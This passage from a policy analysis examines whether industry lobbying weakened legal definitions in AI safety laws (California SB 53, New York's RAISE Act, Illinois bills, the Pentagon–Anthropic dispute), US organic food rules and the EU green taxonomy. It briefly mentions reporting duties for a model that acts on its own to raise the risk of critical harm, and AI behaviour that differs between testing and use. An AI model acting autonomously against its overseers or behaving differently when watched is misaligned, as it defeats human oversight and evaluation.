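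These are good reasons to keep detailed tests out of a statute, but they are much weaker reasons for letting the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did not specify tests either. It prohibited releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and let the developer choose the methods. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release. Developers cannot know in advance what a court will find unreasonable, but courts apply similar standards in negligence cases.

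### California drops its audit

California's first attempt, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024, also had such a standard. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. In August 2024 Wiener dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, from the bill. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes this to stakeholders' worries about institutional overhead. Anthropic had asked for that change among others, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, even if nobody used them for anything risky. The lobbying was intense, but his objection was serious, and the veto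 alone does not show that the companies caused it.

Newsom then asked a working group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener based SB 53 on its report. In July 2025 legislators added yearly outside audits to carry out the group's advice on third-party assessment. The duty would have started only in 2030, to give what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "nascent industry" of auditors time to grow. Legislators had removed the audits by September, and the committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists their removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and made assessments of models used only inside the company confidential.

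The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business associations, including CCIA, wanted amendments. This fits Carpenter and Moss's suggestion that firms unite most easily behind weaker rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the final amendments.

The first four questions can be answered better for SB 53 than for any of the European cases. The July text is public, the opponents are on record, the wording changed, and the developers gained. An official document also attributes the changes to the opposition, a link that is missing for the EU code. It remains unclear who asked for each edit. Wiener's office said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics all took part in the discussions, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's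 to finish line*, and the legislature refused to release its correspondence.

Some of the changes have explanations other than capture. Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million spared smaller companies rather than the largest developers. A shortage of auditors does not explain why the bill lost an audit requirement that was five years away, and Illinois has since set its own for 2028. The removal of the audits is therefore probably a case of capture, though a weak one because Californians still have more protection than they had before the law.

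### New York copies California

RAISE went through a similar change after the legislature passed it. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out the whole text and substituted wording nearly identical to SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. She signed the original bill on 19 December after the sponsors agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026.

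The final law dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the duty to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The June text would have required developers to report any theft of model weights that clearly raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. They would also have had to report a model that acted on its own with the same effect, which would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The June text applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The final law applies most duties only to companies with $500 million in revenue, so a laboratory with billions from investors but few sales can avoid them.

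The sponsors did win some things. They kept the 72-hour deadline, and the final law lets a new office in the state's financial regulator add reporting requirements. The law also became slightly stricter on severe harm, with the threshold falling from 100 people killed or seriously injured to just over 50.

Companies had campaigned hard against the original bill. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attacked one of the sponsors. The investor Ron Conway and the industry association Tech:NYC held fundraisers for Hochul, according to The American Prospect. Senator Andrew Gounardes, the other sponsor, told San Francisco Public Press that he felt a lot of pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations and that Hochul's office insisted on California's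 approach.

Hochul gave a different reason for her changes, writing that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Matching California's law also spares companies a second set of rules. The best evidence that industry did not simply dictate the changes comes from Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Its anonymous sources said that the changes went further than Tech:NYC wanted and that the association preferred some of the original language, though Tech:NYC is only one of the groups that lobbied. The bill was certainly weakened, and lobbying very probably contributed, but Hochul might have chosen California's text without it.

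### Illinois and the federal draft

OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused over $1 billion in damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*) and supported a bill with no such shield. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 3444 also let a developer qualify by accepting the safety requirements of the EU code. Rules that model providers had commented on in the EU could therefore have limited victims' claims in Illinois.

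*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, argues that companies can use safety practices such as model evaluations and alignment techniques to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. SB 3444 fits this argument closely, because a company's own safety plan would have replaced a court's judgement. SB 53 fits it only in part, because it copies the companies' practices but makes them compulsory. The argument is about what companies can do with safety practices, so it does not prove that any company adopted them for that purpose.

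SB 315, the bill that became law, restored the audit that California had dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support. Legislators made late changes at the request of Anthropic, Secure AI, the state's emergency agency and Senate Republicans, including delaying the framework duty from 2027 to 2028. The American Innovators Network, a start-up coalition, called the audits an expensive burden for companies with few or no lawyers. The audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so very few start-ups would face it.

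Anthropic has also tried to write the federal definition of safe AI. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators would need no licence, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

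Illinois does not license auditors either, though it requires them to be competent. The court test would be hard to meet because evidence of imminent danger may arrive too late. But it would add a power that the three states lack, since they can only fine a developer that releases a dangerous model. The override matters more because, if it covered audits, Illinois could lose its only requirement that goes beyond those of California and New York, a few months after Anthropic supported it. The draft shows what one vendor wants, but it cannot be a case of capture unless Congress adopts it.

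### "Unbiased" AI for federal agencies

In federal purchasing, the government has set its own definitions. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and admitting uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, and the order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

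The White House budget office turned this into purchasing guidance in December 2025. Agencies must put the principles into contracts and obtain at least the vendor's usage policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They should not demand the model's weights. The order told the office to give vendors latitude, so a vendor can satisfy much of the definition with documents it writes itself, as it can under SB 53.

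The budget office's 2024 rules had told agencies to look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it. A change of government explains the reversal of that policy, and there is no public sign that vendors asked for it. Vendors now have to satisfy buyers with opposite concerns. If a company adjusts its language model so that hiring software stops rejecting 2% more applicants from one ethnic group, it is doing what European regulators would want, but an American agency might ask whether the adjustment was ideological.

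### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The second federal dispute began over Anthropic's safety terms. The company sold its Claude models for national security work but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

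In August a federal court in California found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. European governments have a similar worry about American cloud companies, but the Pentagon acted against a domestic supplier after it had openly refused a contract term.

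The answers to the five questions suggest that the government drove this change. Hegseth asked for the new wording, which replaced the vendor's restrictions and gave the Pentagon more freedom. Rivals that accept the term can take Anthropic's place, but no public evidence suggests that any of them asked for the designation. It is harder to judge whether the change served the public interest. Anthropic's terms protected Americans from surveillance that might be lawful, but they also let a private company decide which lawful operations the military could carry out with its product. The Pentagon could have addressed that objection by buying from another company, without declaring Anthropic a security risk.

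On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If it refuses, a vendor that limits how the Pentagon may use its model risks losing far more than the contract in dispute, because the designation also affects the Pentagon's other contractors.

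## Organic food in the United States

The official definitions of sovereign, trustworthy and safe AI are only a few years old, so nobody knows how decades of pressure from the companies they bind will affect them. Farmers, food companies and consumer groups have fought over the meaning of "organic" for much longer, since Congress made it a legal term in 1990.

### An industry asks for a law

Organic farming began as a movement of growers who avoided synthetic fertilisers and pesticides and tried to build up the soil instead. As it became a business, it acquired dozens of definitions. According to *National Organic Program* (1997), the US Department of Agriculture's first draft rule, 33 private and 11 state certifiers each had their own standards and marks. A company that made soup from ingredients with different certificates had to get the certifiers to recognise one another's certificates.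 The industry's trade association tried to write a voluntary national standard, failed to get agreement, and petitioned Congress for a mandatory one. Congress responded with the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990.

The Act put USDA in charge but created a 15-member advisory body, the National Organic Standards Board. Four seats are for farmers, two for processors, one for a retailer, one for a certifier, three for environmentalists, three for consumer representatives and one for a scientist. The Board proposes entries for the National List, which names the synthetic substances that organic producers may use and the natural ones they may not. USDA may allow a synthetic substance only if the Board has recommended it.

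A recommendation needs a two-thirds majority, or ten votes. The farmers, processors, retailer and certifier have eight votes between them, so they cannot add a synthetic substance without the support of at least two of the other seven members. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, valued the rule because it gave consumer and environmental representatives a strong role.

### The 1997 draft

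The Board had rejected genetic engineering, irradiation (which kills germs with radiation) and sewage sludge fertiliser for organic food. USDA's December 1997 draft left open whether to allow them and asked for comments. It also listed some synthetic substances that the Board had not recommended.

A *New York Times* editorial suspected industry or political pressure. White House papers from the following May give a different explanation. Kagan and Katzen (1998), in *USDA's Proposed Organic Rule*, told the president's chief of staff that USDA had asked about the three practices because they might improve safety and were consistent with the administration's policy. Elena Kagan was then a domestic policy adviser. The White House budget office worried that shoppers would take "organic" to mean "safer" without evidence, and suggested a disclaimer on the label. One of its officials complained that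 it was unclear "whether we are dealing with Commerce, Science, or Religion". NACWA, an association of sewage agencies with a stake in the answer, alerted its members to the question about sludge. But the memos mention no request from a biotechnology or food company, so government policy is the better-documented cause.

The draft drew 275,603 comments, a record for USDA, and almost all of those on the three practices opposed them. Food Online's *USDA Will Make Changes to Organic Standards Rule* (1998) reported that the agriculture secretary, Dan Glickman, promised in May 1998 to exclude all three. USDA's second draft, *National Organic Program* (2000), excluded them and allowed a synthetic substance only if the Board had recommended it. The final rule followed in December 2000 and took effect in October 2002.

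USDA excluded the three practices even though it saw no evidence that they were dangerous. It reasoned that "organic" was a marketing standard and should therefore match what consumers expected. Organic growers had a commercial reason to agree, because a looser rule would have let conventional farms sell their food as organic. Glickman told the White House that the growers feared for the viability and profitability of their market. Weakening the organic standard therefore had opponents with money at stake, whereas there were no such opponents when California legislators cut the audits from SB 53.

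### Can food be 75% organic?

US law has a category for food that is 75% organic, although CISPE, the cloud association that attacked the European Commission's sovereignty score, argued that nothing can be 75% organic. The current rules, in eCFR's *Labels, Labeling, and Market Information*, set four tiers based on the share of organic ingredients by weight or volume, excluding water and salt.

| Organic ingredients | What the front of the package may say | USDA seal |
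|---|---|---|
| 100% | "100 percent organic" | Yes |
| At least 95% | "Organic" | Yes |
| At least 70% | "Made with organic" and up to three ingredients or food groups | No |
| Below 70% | Nothing; organic items may be marked in the ingredient list | No |

If a kilogram of muesli contains 750 grams of organic oats and raisins and 250 grams of conventional nuts, the maker may write "made with organic oats and raisins" and state that the product is 75% organic, but may not call it "organic muesli" or use the seal. If the organic share were 94.9%, the maker would have to round it down to 94% and still could not use the seal.

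Taken literally, CISPE's claim is wrong about American food, though CISPE is right that such food cannot be labelled simply "organic". EU law is closer to CISPE's view because it has no "made with" tier and does not allow the word in the name of a product that is less than 95% organic. Even in the EU, the maker of the muesli could mark the organic ingredients in the list and give their percentage.

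The organic percentage of muesli also differs from the Commission's score because it adds up only weights, whereas the Commission added marks for encryption keys to marks for carbon emissions. The food rules also set conditions that no percentage can offset. Even the conventional nuts in "made with organic" muesli must be produced without genetic engineering, irradiation or sewage sludge. The Commission's minimum level serves the same purpose for a cloud service. USDA's draft of March 2000 set the lower limit of the "made with" tier at 50%, and the final rule raised it.

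### Synthetic ingredients

The best-documented fight over the definition was about the remaining 5% of an "organic" product. The 1990 Act originally forbade certified processors to "add any synthetic ingredient", but USDA's rule listed 38 synthetic substances they could use. Arthur Harvey, an organic blueberry grower and inspector, sued USDA in October 2002, at first without a lawyer.

In January 2005 a federal appeals court agreed with Harvey on this point. In *Harvey v. Veneman*, Judge Schwarzer (2005) held that the Act allowed exceptions for some synthetic substances in growing food but not in processing it. Harvey also defeated a rule that let dairy herds converting to organic production eat feed that was only 80% organic for nine months. USDA had until June 2006 to write new rules and until June 2007 to enforce them, according to Vina (2005), in *Harvey v. Veneman and the National Organic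 Program*, a legal analysis for Congress.

Congress changed the law first, in November 2005. It limited the ban to synthetic ingredients "not appearing on the National List" and deleted the clause the court had relied on. According to Warner's report in *The New York Times* that autumn, the Organic Trade Association, which represents large and small companies, had proposed the amendment and pushed for it for months, and Republicans on the agriculture spending subcommittee inserted it at the last minute. A lobbyist for Altria, the majority owner of Kraft, also worked on the issue. Dean Foods' organic subsidiary and Smucker supported the association but said they had not lobbied themselves. In *CU Derides Dark-of-Night Weakening of Organic Law*, Consumers Union counted more than 325,000 constituents and 200 organic companies against the change.

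Harvey went back to court and lost. In *Harvey v. Johanns*, Selya (2007) found that Congress had meant "to pull the legs out from under that decision".

The industry asked for this text and got it, so two parts of the Carpenter and Moss standard, intent and effect, are clearly met. Whether the public lost depends on the starting point. The amendment weakened the label compared with the 1990 Act, but left it unchanged compared with the rule that USDA had applied since 2002. Many of the permitted substances were as ordinary as baking powder and carbon dioxide. The dairy industry's account, IDFA's *Congress restores national organic program provisions*, estimates that more than 90% of organic foods with several ingredients would otherwise have lost their organic status. But the makers could have accurately relabelled a frozen lasagne as "made with organic tomatoes". The amendment was at most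 weak capture, in which consumers lost a stricter seal that the law had promised but USDA had never delivered.

The amendment also gave USDA a new power to create emergency procedures allowing a non-organic farm ingredient for up to 12 months when no organic version was on the market. Vina noted that Congress did not define an emergency. The chief operating officer of Earthbound Farm, then the country's largest grower of organic produce, feared that companies would claim an exemption whenever an organic ingredient was too expensive.

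Synthetic additives were allowed in organic baby formula without any amendment. Kindy and Layton (2009) reported in *The Washington Post* that USDA employees had found in 2006 that some of these additives broke federal standards. Formula makers lobbied a programme manager, who overruled her staff, and by 2009 the additives were in 90% of organic formula. The Organic Trade Association dismissed the article as "old news and urban legends", according to *Organic Trade Association refutes inaccuracies in Washington Post article* in Quality Assurance Magazine. Comparing only the wording of the rules would miss this case, so the question "what changed?" has to cover how officials apply a definition as well as how they write it.

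### Growing without soil

Hydroponic growers feed plants through water instead of soil. In 2010 the Board recommended against certifying their crops as organic. USDA didn't act on the advice, and some certifiers approved these growers while others refused. By November 2016, more than 100 foreign and domestic growers had certificates, according to a legal complaint that Food Dive described. The complaint came from the Cornucopia Institute, which campaigns for small organic farms.

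The Board's membership had changed by the time it voted again in November 2017. Some people wanted the Board to certify only crops grown in the ground, others wanted to admit hydroponics under strong standards, and a third group would have allowed containers of soil with restrictions (Organic Trade Association, 2017). A motion to ban hydroponic systems and aquaponic systems, which use water from fish tanks, failed by seven votes to eight (National Organic Standards Board, *Formal Recommendation*, 2017). A compromise on containers also failed. It would have required at least half of a plant's nitrogen to be in the container before planting and no more than 20% to come from liquid feed. The only ban that passed was on aeroponics, in which roots hang in misted air.

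The proposed ban on hydroponics also needed ten votes and fell three short. The two-thirds rule makes it hard for industry to add a synthetic substance, and equally hard for critics to ban a practice that USDA already tolerates.

USDA then announced in *Status of Organic Hydroponics, Aquaponics, Aeroponics* that certification of these systems had been allowed since the programme began. The Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, petitioned USDA for a ban and sued when USDA refused. It argued that the Act requires farm plans to foster soil fertility, which a farm without soil cannot do. USDA read the clause as applying only to crops grown in soil. In *Center for Food Safety v. Vilsack* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal because no part of the Act clearly rules out hydroponics. The judges gave USDA great deference and left open whether its existing regulations already forbid the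 practice. The court therefore left the decision to USDA and did not rule that hydroponic food is organic.

Kern, of a Carolina farmers' group, pointed out that the winners were container growers who already sold certified produce. Farmers who bear the cost of building up soil have to compete with them under the same seal. The container growers' win is weak evidence of capture, though, because the National Sea Grant Law Center notes that USDA dates its interpretation to 1995 or earlier, so the growers were defending an existing position. Some of the farmers who lost set up an additional label, the Real Organic Project, for crops grown in soil and animals kept on pasture.

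### Room for animals

The early rules required organic livestock to have outdoor access but left the amount vague. In 2005 Warner visited an organic dairy in Colorado with 5,200 cows and saw only a few hundred on grass. The Board wanted cows to get at least 30% of their diet from pasture for at least 120 days a year, and USDA adopted that standard in 2010.

Rules on outdoor access for poultry took longer. Some large egg producers gave their hens only a roofed porch with a solid floor and counted it as outdoor space. In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, USDA issued a rule that required real outdoor space and limited crowding. The Trump administration delayed the rule, and USDA (2017) proposed to withdraw it that December. USDA received about 72,000 comments, the great majority against withdrawal, but withdrew the rule in March 2018. It argued that the 1990 Act did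 not give it the power to regulate this kind of animal welfare and that the costs were too high. The Biden administration issued a similar rule in November 2023.

The Organic Trade Association had lobbied for the synthetic-ingredients amendment, but this time it supported the stricter standard and sued USDA to save the 2017 rule. Conventional livestock groups such as the National Pork Producers Council had opposed the rule, partly because they feared it would set a precedent for other farms. USDA's withdrawal of the rule benefited the egg companies with porches, and its restoration benefits producers who already gave their hens land. Both reversals followed a change of president, which explains their timing better than any single company's lobbying.

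The second Trump administration had not removed the rule from the federal code by August 2026. That month, Lexaris' *7 CFR Part 205* still listed the rule's sections on poultry housing, transport and slaughter. Existing poultry farms have until January 2029 to provide the required space, so many hens have yet to benefit.

### Who sits on the Board

The reserved seats protect the definition only if the people they are reserved for fill them. In Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012), the Act kept the four farmer seats for individuals who "own or operate" an organic farm. USDA nevertheless gave one to a manager at Driscoll's, a large berry company, and another to an employee of an egg business. Two farmers who had applied for seats sued in 2016. Congress legalized such appointments in the 2018 Farm Bill, and the current U.S. Code section, *National Organic Standards Board*, also allows "employees of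 such individuals".

There is a practical case for the change. Board members are volunteers who must read technical reviews and travel to meetings, and a company can spare an employee more easily than a family farm can spare its owner. But an employee also has to consider the employer's products, and the change shifted votes towards larger businesses without altering the allocation of seats.

A procedural change in 2013 did more to weaken the Board's control. Each substance on the National List comes up for review every five years. Before the change, a synthetic substance left the list unless two thirds of the Board voted to keep it. USDA reversed the default, so a substance now stays unless two thirds vote to remove it. Six members can therefore keep a substance on the list when the other nine want to remove it.

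### Paid certifiers and false grain

Farms pay private or state certifiers, which USDA accredits. The Act forbids certifiers to inspect a business in which they have a commercial interest or to accept anything beyond set fees. USDA also bars them from advising clients on how to overcome obstacles to certification, even for free. Without this ban, a certifier whose bad advice led a farmer to break the rules would have to choose between reporting the violation and protecting its own reputation. Harvey challenged the ban as well, and Schwarzer upheld it.

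Despite these rules, Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, sold more than $142 million of grain between 2010 and 2017, most of it falsely labelled as organic. He used genuine certificates for some of his fields to sell conventional grain, sometimes mixed with a little organic grain. Organic and conventional corn look the same, and organic grain sells for much more. A judge sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2019. In 2017 *The Washington Post* traced 36 million pounds of soybeans that left Ukraine as conventional and reached California, by way of Turkey, with organic papers.

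An annual farm visit does little to prevent this kind of fraud, because the false claim can be made later in the supply chain. USDA's original rules exempted many of the businesses that handle food after it leaves the farm. In 2005, Schwarzer upheld one of these exemptions, for wholesalers that handle only packaged goods. He reasoned correctly that they could not contaminate the food, but they could still falsify its documents.

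USDA closed much of the gap with the Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, which it published in January 2023 and has enforced since March 2024. Most brokers and traders now need certification, and every organic import needs an electronic certificate. Certifiers, which are still paid by their clients, must make unannounced inspections of at least 5% of those clients each year. They must also compare the amount a business sells with the amount it could have grown or bought, which is the check most likely to have exposed Constant. The Organic Trade Association supported the rule, which helps honest American growers because imports falsely sold as organic had pushed down their prices.

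### Did large companies ruin the label?

*Corporate cooptation of organic and fair trade standards* (Daniel Jaffee and Philip Howard, 2010) argues that organic food and fair trade, a label for better terms for farmers in poor countries, followed a similar course. In both, a movement created a standard as an alternative to the conventional food industry, the market grew, and large companies then joined it and pressed to renegotiate the standard to suit their existing business. In the organic case, the law gave those companies official bodies to lobby, including USDA, the National Organic Standards Board and Congress. Major food companies had bought most small independent organic firms by the time the federal programme started in 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times article *USDA organic label is under fire*.

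The article is a history of two cases, chosen because campaigners had already complained of co-optation. It shows convincingly how the process can work but cannot show how often large firms dilute a standard or what would have happened without them. The animal welfare rule and the enforcement rule also don't fit the pattern well, since the main trade association, including its large members, wanted both to be strict.

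Defenders of the large companies point to scale. USDA estimated retail sales of organic food at about $6 billion in 1999, in a release carried by SeedQuest (2000). Sales of all organic products reached $14.6 billion in 2005, according to a trade association survey cited in the Clarkson testimony to the Senate, and $71.6 billion in 2024. Supermarkets needed suppliers with large volumes, and big companies use no synthetic pesticides, with few exceptions, on the land they farm organically.

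The market grew many times over, but the number of organic farms grew much less. USDA's release put the number of organic farmers at about 12,200 in 2000, and its survey for 2021 found about 17,400 certified farms. The two figures do not count quite the same thing, but a rise of this size cannot account for the market's growth. Larger farms, imports and higher prices must have supplied much of the difference. Scale spread organic food far more than it spread small-scale organic farming.

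### What carries over to AI

JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act, could directly copy the Board's reserved seats and two-thirds rule. Consumer groups and trade unions can now take part in its drafting but cannot vote. Adopting both would let them block a looser text without excluding the vendors' experts. The new rules would have to specify what happens when neither side reaches two thirds, since the 2013 change shows that this default can matter more than the number of seats.

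Public pressure will be harder to reproduce for AI. Organic shoppers see the label every week, and USDA received more than a quarter of a million comments. The EU's opening consultations on its code of practice and its cloud law drew fewer than 450 responses each. Organic farmers also lose sales when the definition is loosened. European cloud companies have a similar stake in disputes over "sovereign", but no comparable group of vendors earns its living from a strict definition of "safe".

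Harvey could sue because he bought organic food and the 1990 Act contained a plain prohibition that a judge could compare with USDA's rule. A Californian who doubts an AI developer's safety framework has neither advantage, because SB 53 sets no threshold and leaves fines to the attorney general.

Shoppers may take "organic", a label for how food is produced, to mean "safer". Buyers of AI may likewise take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers a company's procedures, as proof that its product is safe.

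The biggest difference between certifying organic food and certifying AI is how easily inspectors can check the claims. An organic inspector can walk a field, test a leaf for pesticide and compare the tonnes sold with the acres planted, yet Constant still cheated for seven years. The location of a data centre and the citizenship of its staff are about as easy to check. Ownership is harder to check, because influence can also come through licences and supply contracts. A model's behaviour is harder still, because it varies with the question, can change with the next update and may differ between testing and use. An AI inspector therefore needs repeated access to the system customers use, including after certification.

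## Sustainable investment in the European Union

A "sustainable" investment fund is harder to inspect than an organic field because it owns small parts of many companies, each of which does many things. Two EU laws give the word a legal meaning. The Taxonomy Regulation of 2020 sets the conditions under which a single business activity, such as making cement or generating electricity, counts as environmentally sustainable. The Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation of 2019 sets out what fund managers must tell investors about products they present as green. Governments were the main force behind the most disputed change to the Taxonomy's definition. Fund managers changed the disclosure regulation's definition by using a reporting rule as a sales label.

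### A list with numbers in it

An activity qualifies under the Taxonomy if it contributes substantially to at least one of six environmental objectives, such as limiting climate change or protecting biodiversity, and does no significant harm to the others. The company must also meet minimum social standards. The European Commission turns these tests into "technical screening criteria", many of them numerical, for each activity. It sets these criteria by delegated act, the same instrument it would use to revise the four cloud assurance levels.

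Investing in the activities on the list is voluntary, but large companies have to report how much of their turnover and capital spending meets the criteria. Other schemes build on the same list. The Bundestag's *Urteil des Gerichts der EU vom 10. September 2025* (2025), a research note for German members of parliament, gives the EU's green bond standard as an example. A power company that qualifies may attract more investors and borrow more cheaply.

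A technical expert group of 35 people from finance, industry, universities and campaign groups drew up the first criteria and finished its work in 2020. For electricity, the group proposed a limit of 100 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, which would apply to every fuel and fall to zero by 2050. CO2-equivalent also counts methane and other gases by their warming effect. The group could not settle whether nuclear waste did significant harm, so it left nuclear power off the list and asked for further study. The Platform on Sustainable Finance, a larger advisory body with a similar mix of members, replaced the group in late 2020. The Commission must consult the Platform on each delegated act but does not have to follow its advice.

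### Two limits for gas

The Commission left gas and nuclear power out of its first climate criteria in 2021. On 31 December, it sent the Platform a draft that included both and gave it until 12 January to reply. According to Agence Europe's *EU taxonomy, ‘Platform on Sustainable Finance’ forced to change its response*, the Platform's chair, Nathan Fabian, said members would have to send individual comments because there was no time to reach a consensus. The Commission then extended the deadline by nine days.

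The draft kept the 100-gram limit for gas plants but added a second way to qualify.

| Limit | What it measures | Role for gas plants |
|---|---|---|
| 100 g per kWh | Emissions over the whole life cycle, including leaks from wells and pipelines | First route; the benchmark for other power sources too |
| 270 g per kWh | Direct emissions from the plant only | Second route |
| 550 kg per kW of capacity a year, averaged over 20 years | Direct emissions from the plant only | Alternative to the 270 g limit |

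The second route was open only to plants with a construction permit by the end of 2030. The plant also had to replace a dirtier one, such as a coal plant, and switch completely to renewable or low-carbon gas by the end of 2035.

Covington's *Gas and Nuclear Activities in the EU Taxonomy Regulation* (2022) points out that a gas plant can hardly meet the 100-gram limit without measures such as capturing its carbon. Even a very efficient modern plant emits about 330 grams per kilowatt-hour directly, so it would also fail the 270-gram limit unless it burned some cleaner gas. The 20-year average is much easier to meet because it allows a total of 11,000 kilograms of emissions per kilowatt of capacity. Such a plant, running 5,000 hours a year, would emit 1,650 kilograms per kilowatt annually. It could do this for about six and a half years and still pass, provided it emitted almost nothing afterwards.

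The EU Platform on Sustainable Finance's *Response to the Complementary Delegated Act* (2022) objected that the Commission had set an entry condition for the green list at 270 grams, the figure the existing criteria used to mark significant harm. Members also pointed out that the second route left out methane leaks and the emissions from making the replacement gas. They calculated that a new plant using this route would start above the harm threshold and might not get down to 100 grams within 20 years. They wanted the Commission to delete the route.

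The Commission argued that gas would speed up the exit from coal. Direct emissions from gas plants are well under half those from coal plants, so the gain is large if the coal plant would otherwise have kept running. But the Platform noted that 59 gigawatts of European coal capacity were already due to close by 2035, and the draft did not distinguish between replacing those plants and replacing others. The Platform's own calculation, however, left out fuel prices and emission rules, either of which might lead owners to run gas plants less.

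Nuclear power has almost no direct emissions, and the Platform accepted that existing reactors help limit climate change. It objected to the draft's waste rules, which required a country only to have a plan for a disposal site for highly radioactive waste to be operating by 2050. The draft also admitted new reactors with building permits issued as late as 2045, which might start up too late to help meet the EU's 2050 climate target. Members disagreed about some technical points, such as whether accident-resistant fuel was already on the market.

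The Platform proposed a compromise, an "amber" category for activities between 100 and 270 grams that were improving but not yet green. The Commission kept gas and nuclear on the green list. According to Linklaters' *EU Taxonomy*, the Commission described its changes to the draft as tweaks rather than a major rewrite. One change dropped the requirement that gas plants burn a rising share of cleaner gas from 2026 and 2030, leaving only the 2035 deadline. Genicot's *EU taxonomy, Platform on Sustainable Finance chairman deplores clear abandonment* reports Fabian's response that gas and nuclear might have a role in the transition, but "their place is not in the Green Taxonomy". PRI, an investors' network, similarly criticised a shift from science to "political and energy market considerations", but Fabian was a senior manager there, so its statement adds little independent support.

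### Governments and companies

Governments pressed for both gas and nuclear power. In December 2020 ten governments, including Poland's and Romania's, objected to the 100-gram limit for gas. In October 2021 ministers from France and nine other countries published a joint appeal for nuclear power. Enerdata's *EU Court upholds nuclear and gas green label, rejects Austria’s challenge* attributes the decision to label both as green to pressure from countries including France, Poland and Romania, while IPE, a magazine for pension investors, names Germany and France.

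The Bundestag note, however, lists Germany as an opponent. Germany rejected nuclear power but wanted gas as a temporary substitute for coal, and in January 2022 it told the Commission that the 2026 and 2030 fuel targets were unrealistic. The Commission then dropped them. Putting both fuels in one act helped the Commission find enough support, since a government that disliked one might still want the other. Austria, Spain and Denmark remained opposed, according to ESG Post's *Austria loses EU court fight over ‘green’ label for gas and nuclear*.

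Eurogas, the gas industry's association, and Foratom, its nuclear counterpart, also campaigned to have their fuels included. But governments had the votes to block an act, and they had their own reasons, such as coal exits, energy bills and reactors already in service.

State ownership makes it hard to separate the two kinds of influence. In 2022 the French state owned more than 80% of EDF, which runs France's reactors, and the Polish and Romanian states controlled large power companies. When a French minister argued for nuclear power, she was speaking for a government that was also EDF's main shareholder. Carpenter and Moss's test has no rule for counting state-owned companies.

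The definition became looser than the experts wanted. There is much stronger evidence that governments caused this than that companies did, so the case does not meet the standard for regulatory capture. It is a better example of governments changing a technical definition to fit their energy policies.

In July 2022, 278 members of the European Parliament voted to reject the act, short of the 353 needed. Rejection by the Council would have required 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Because opponents must assemble a majority to block an act, the Commission can pass a disputed definition that would not have won a majority vote.

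### What the court decided

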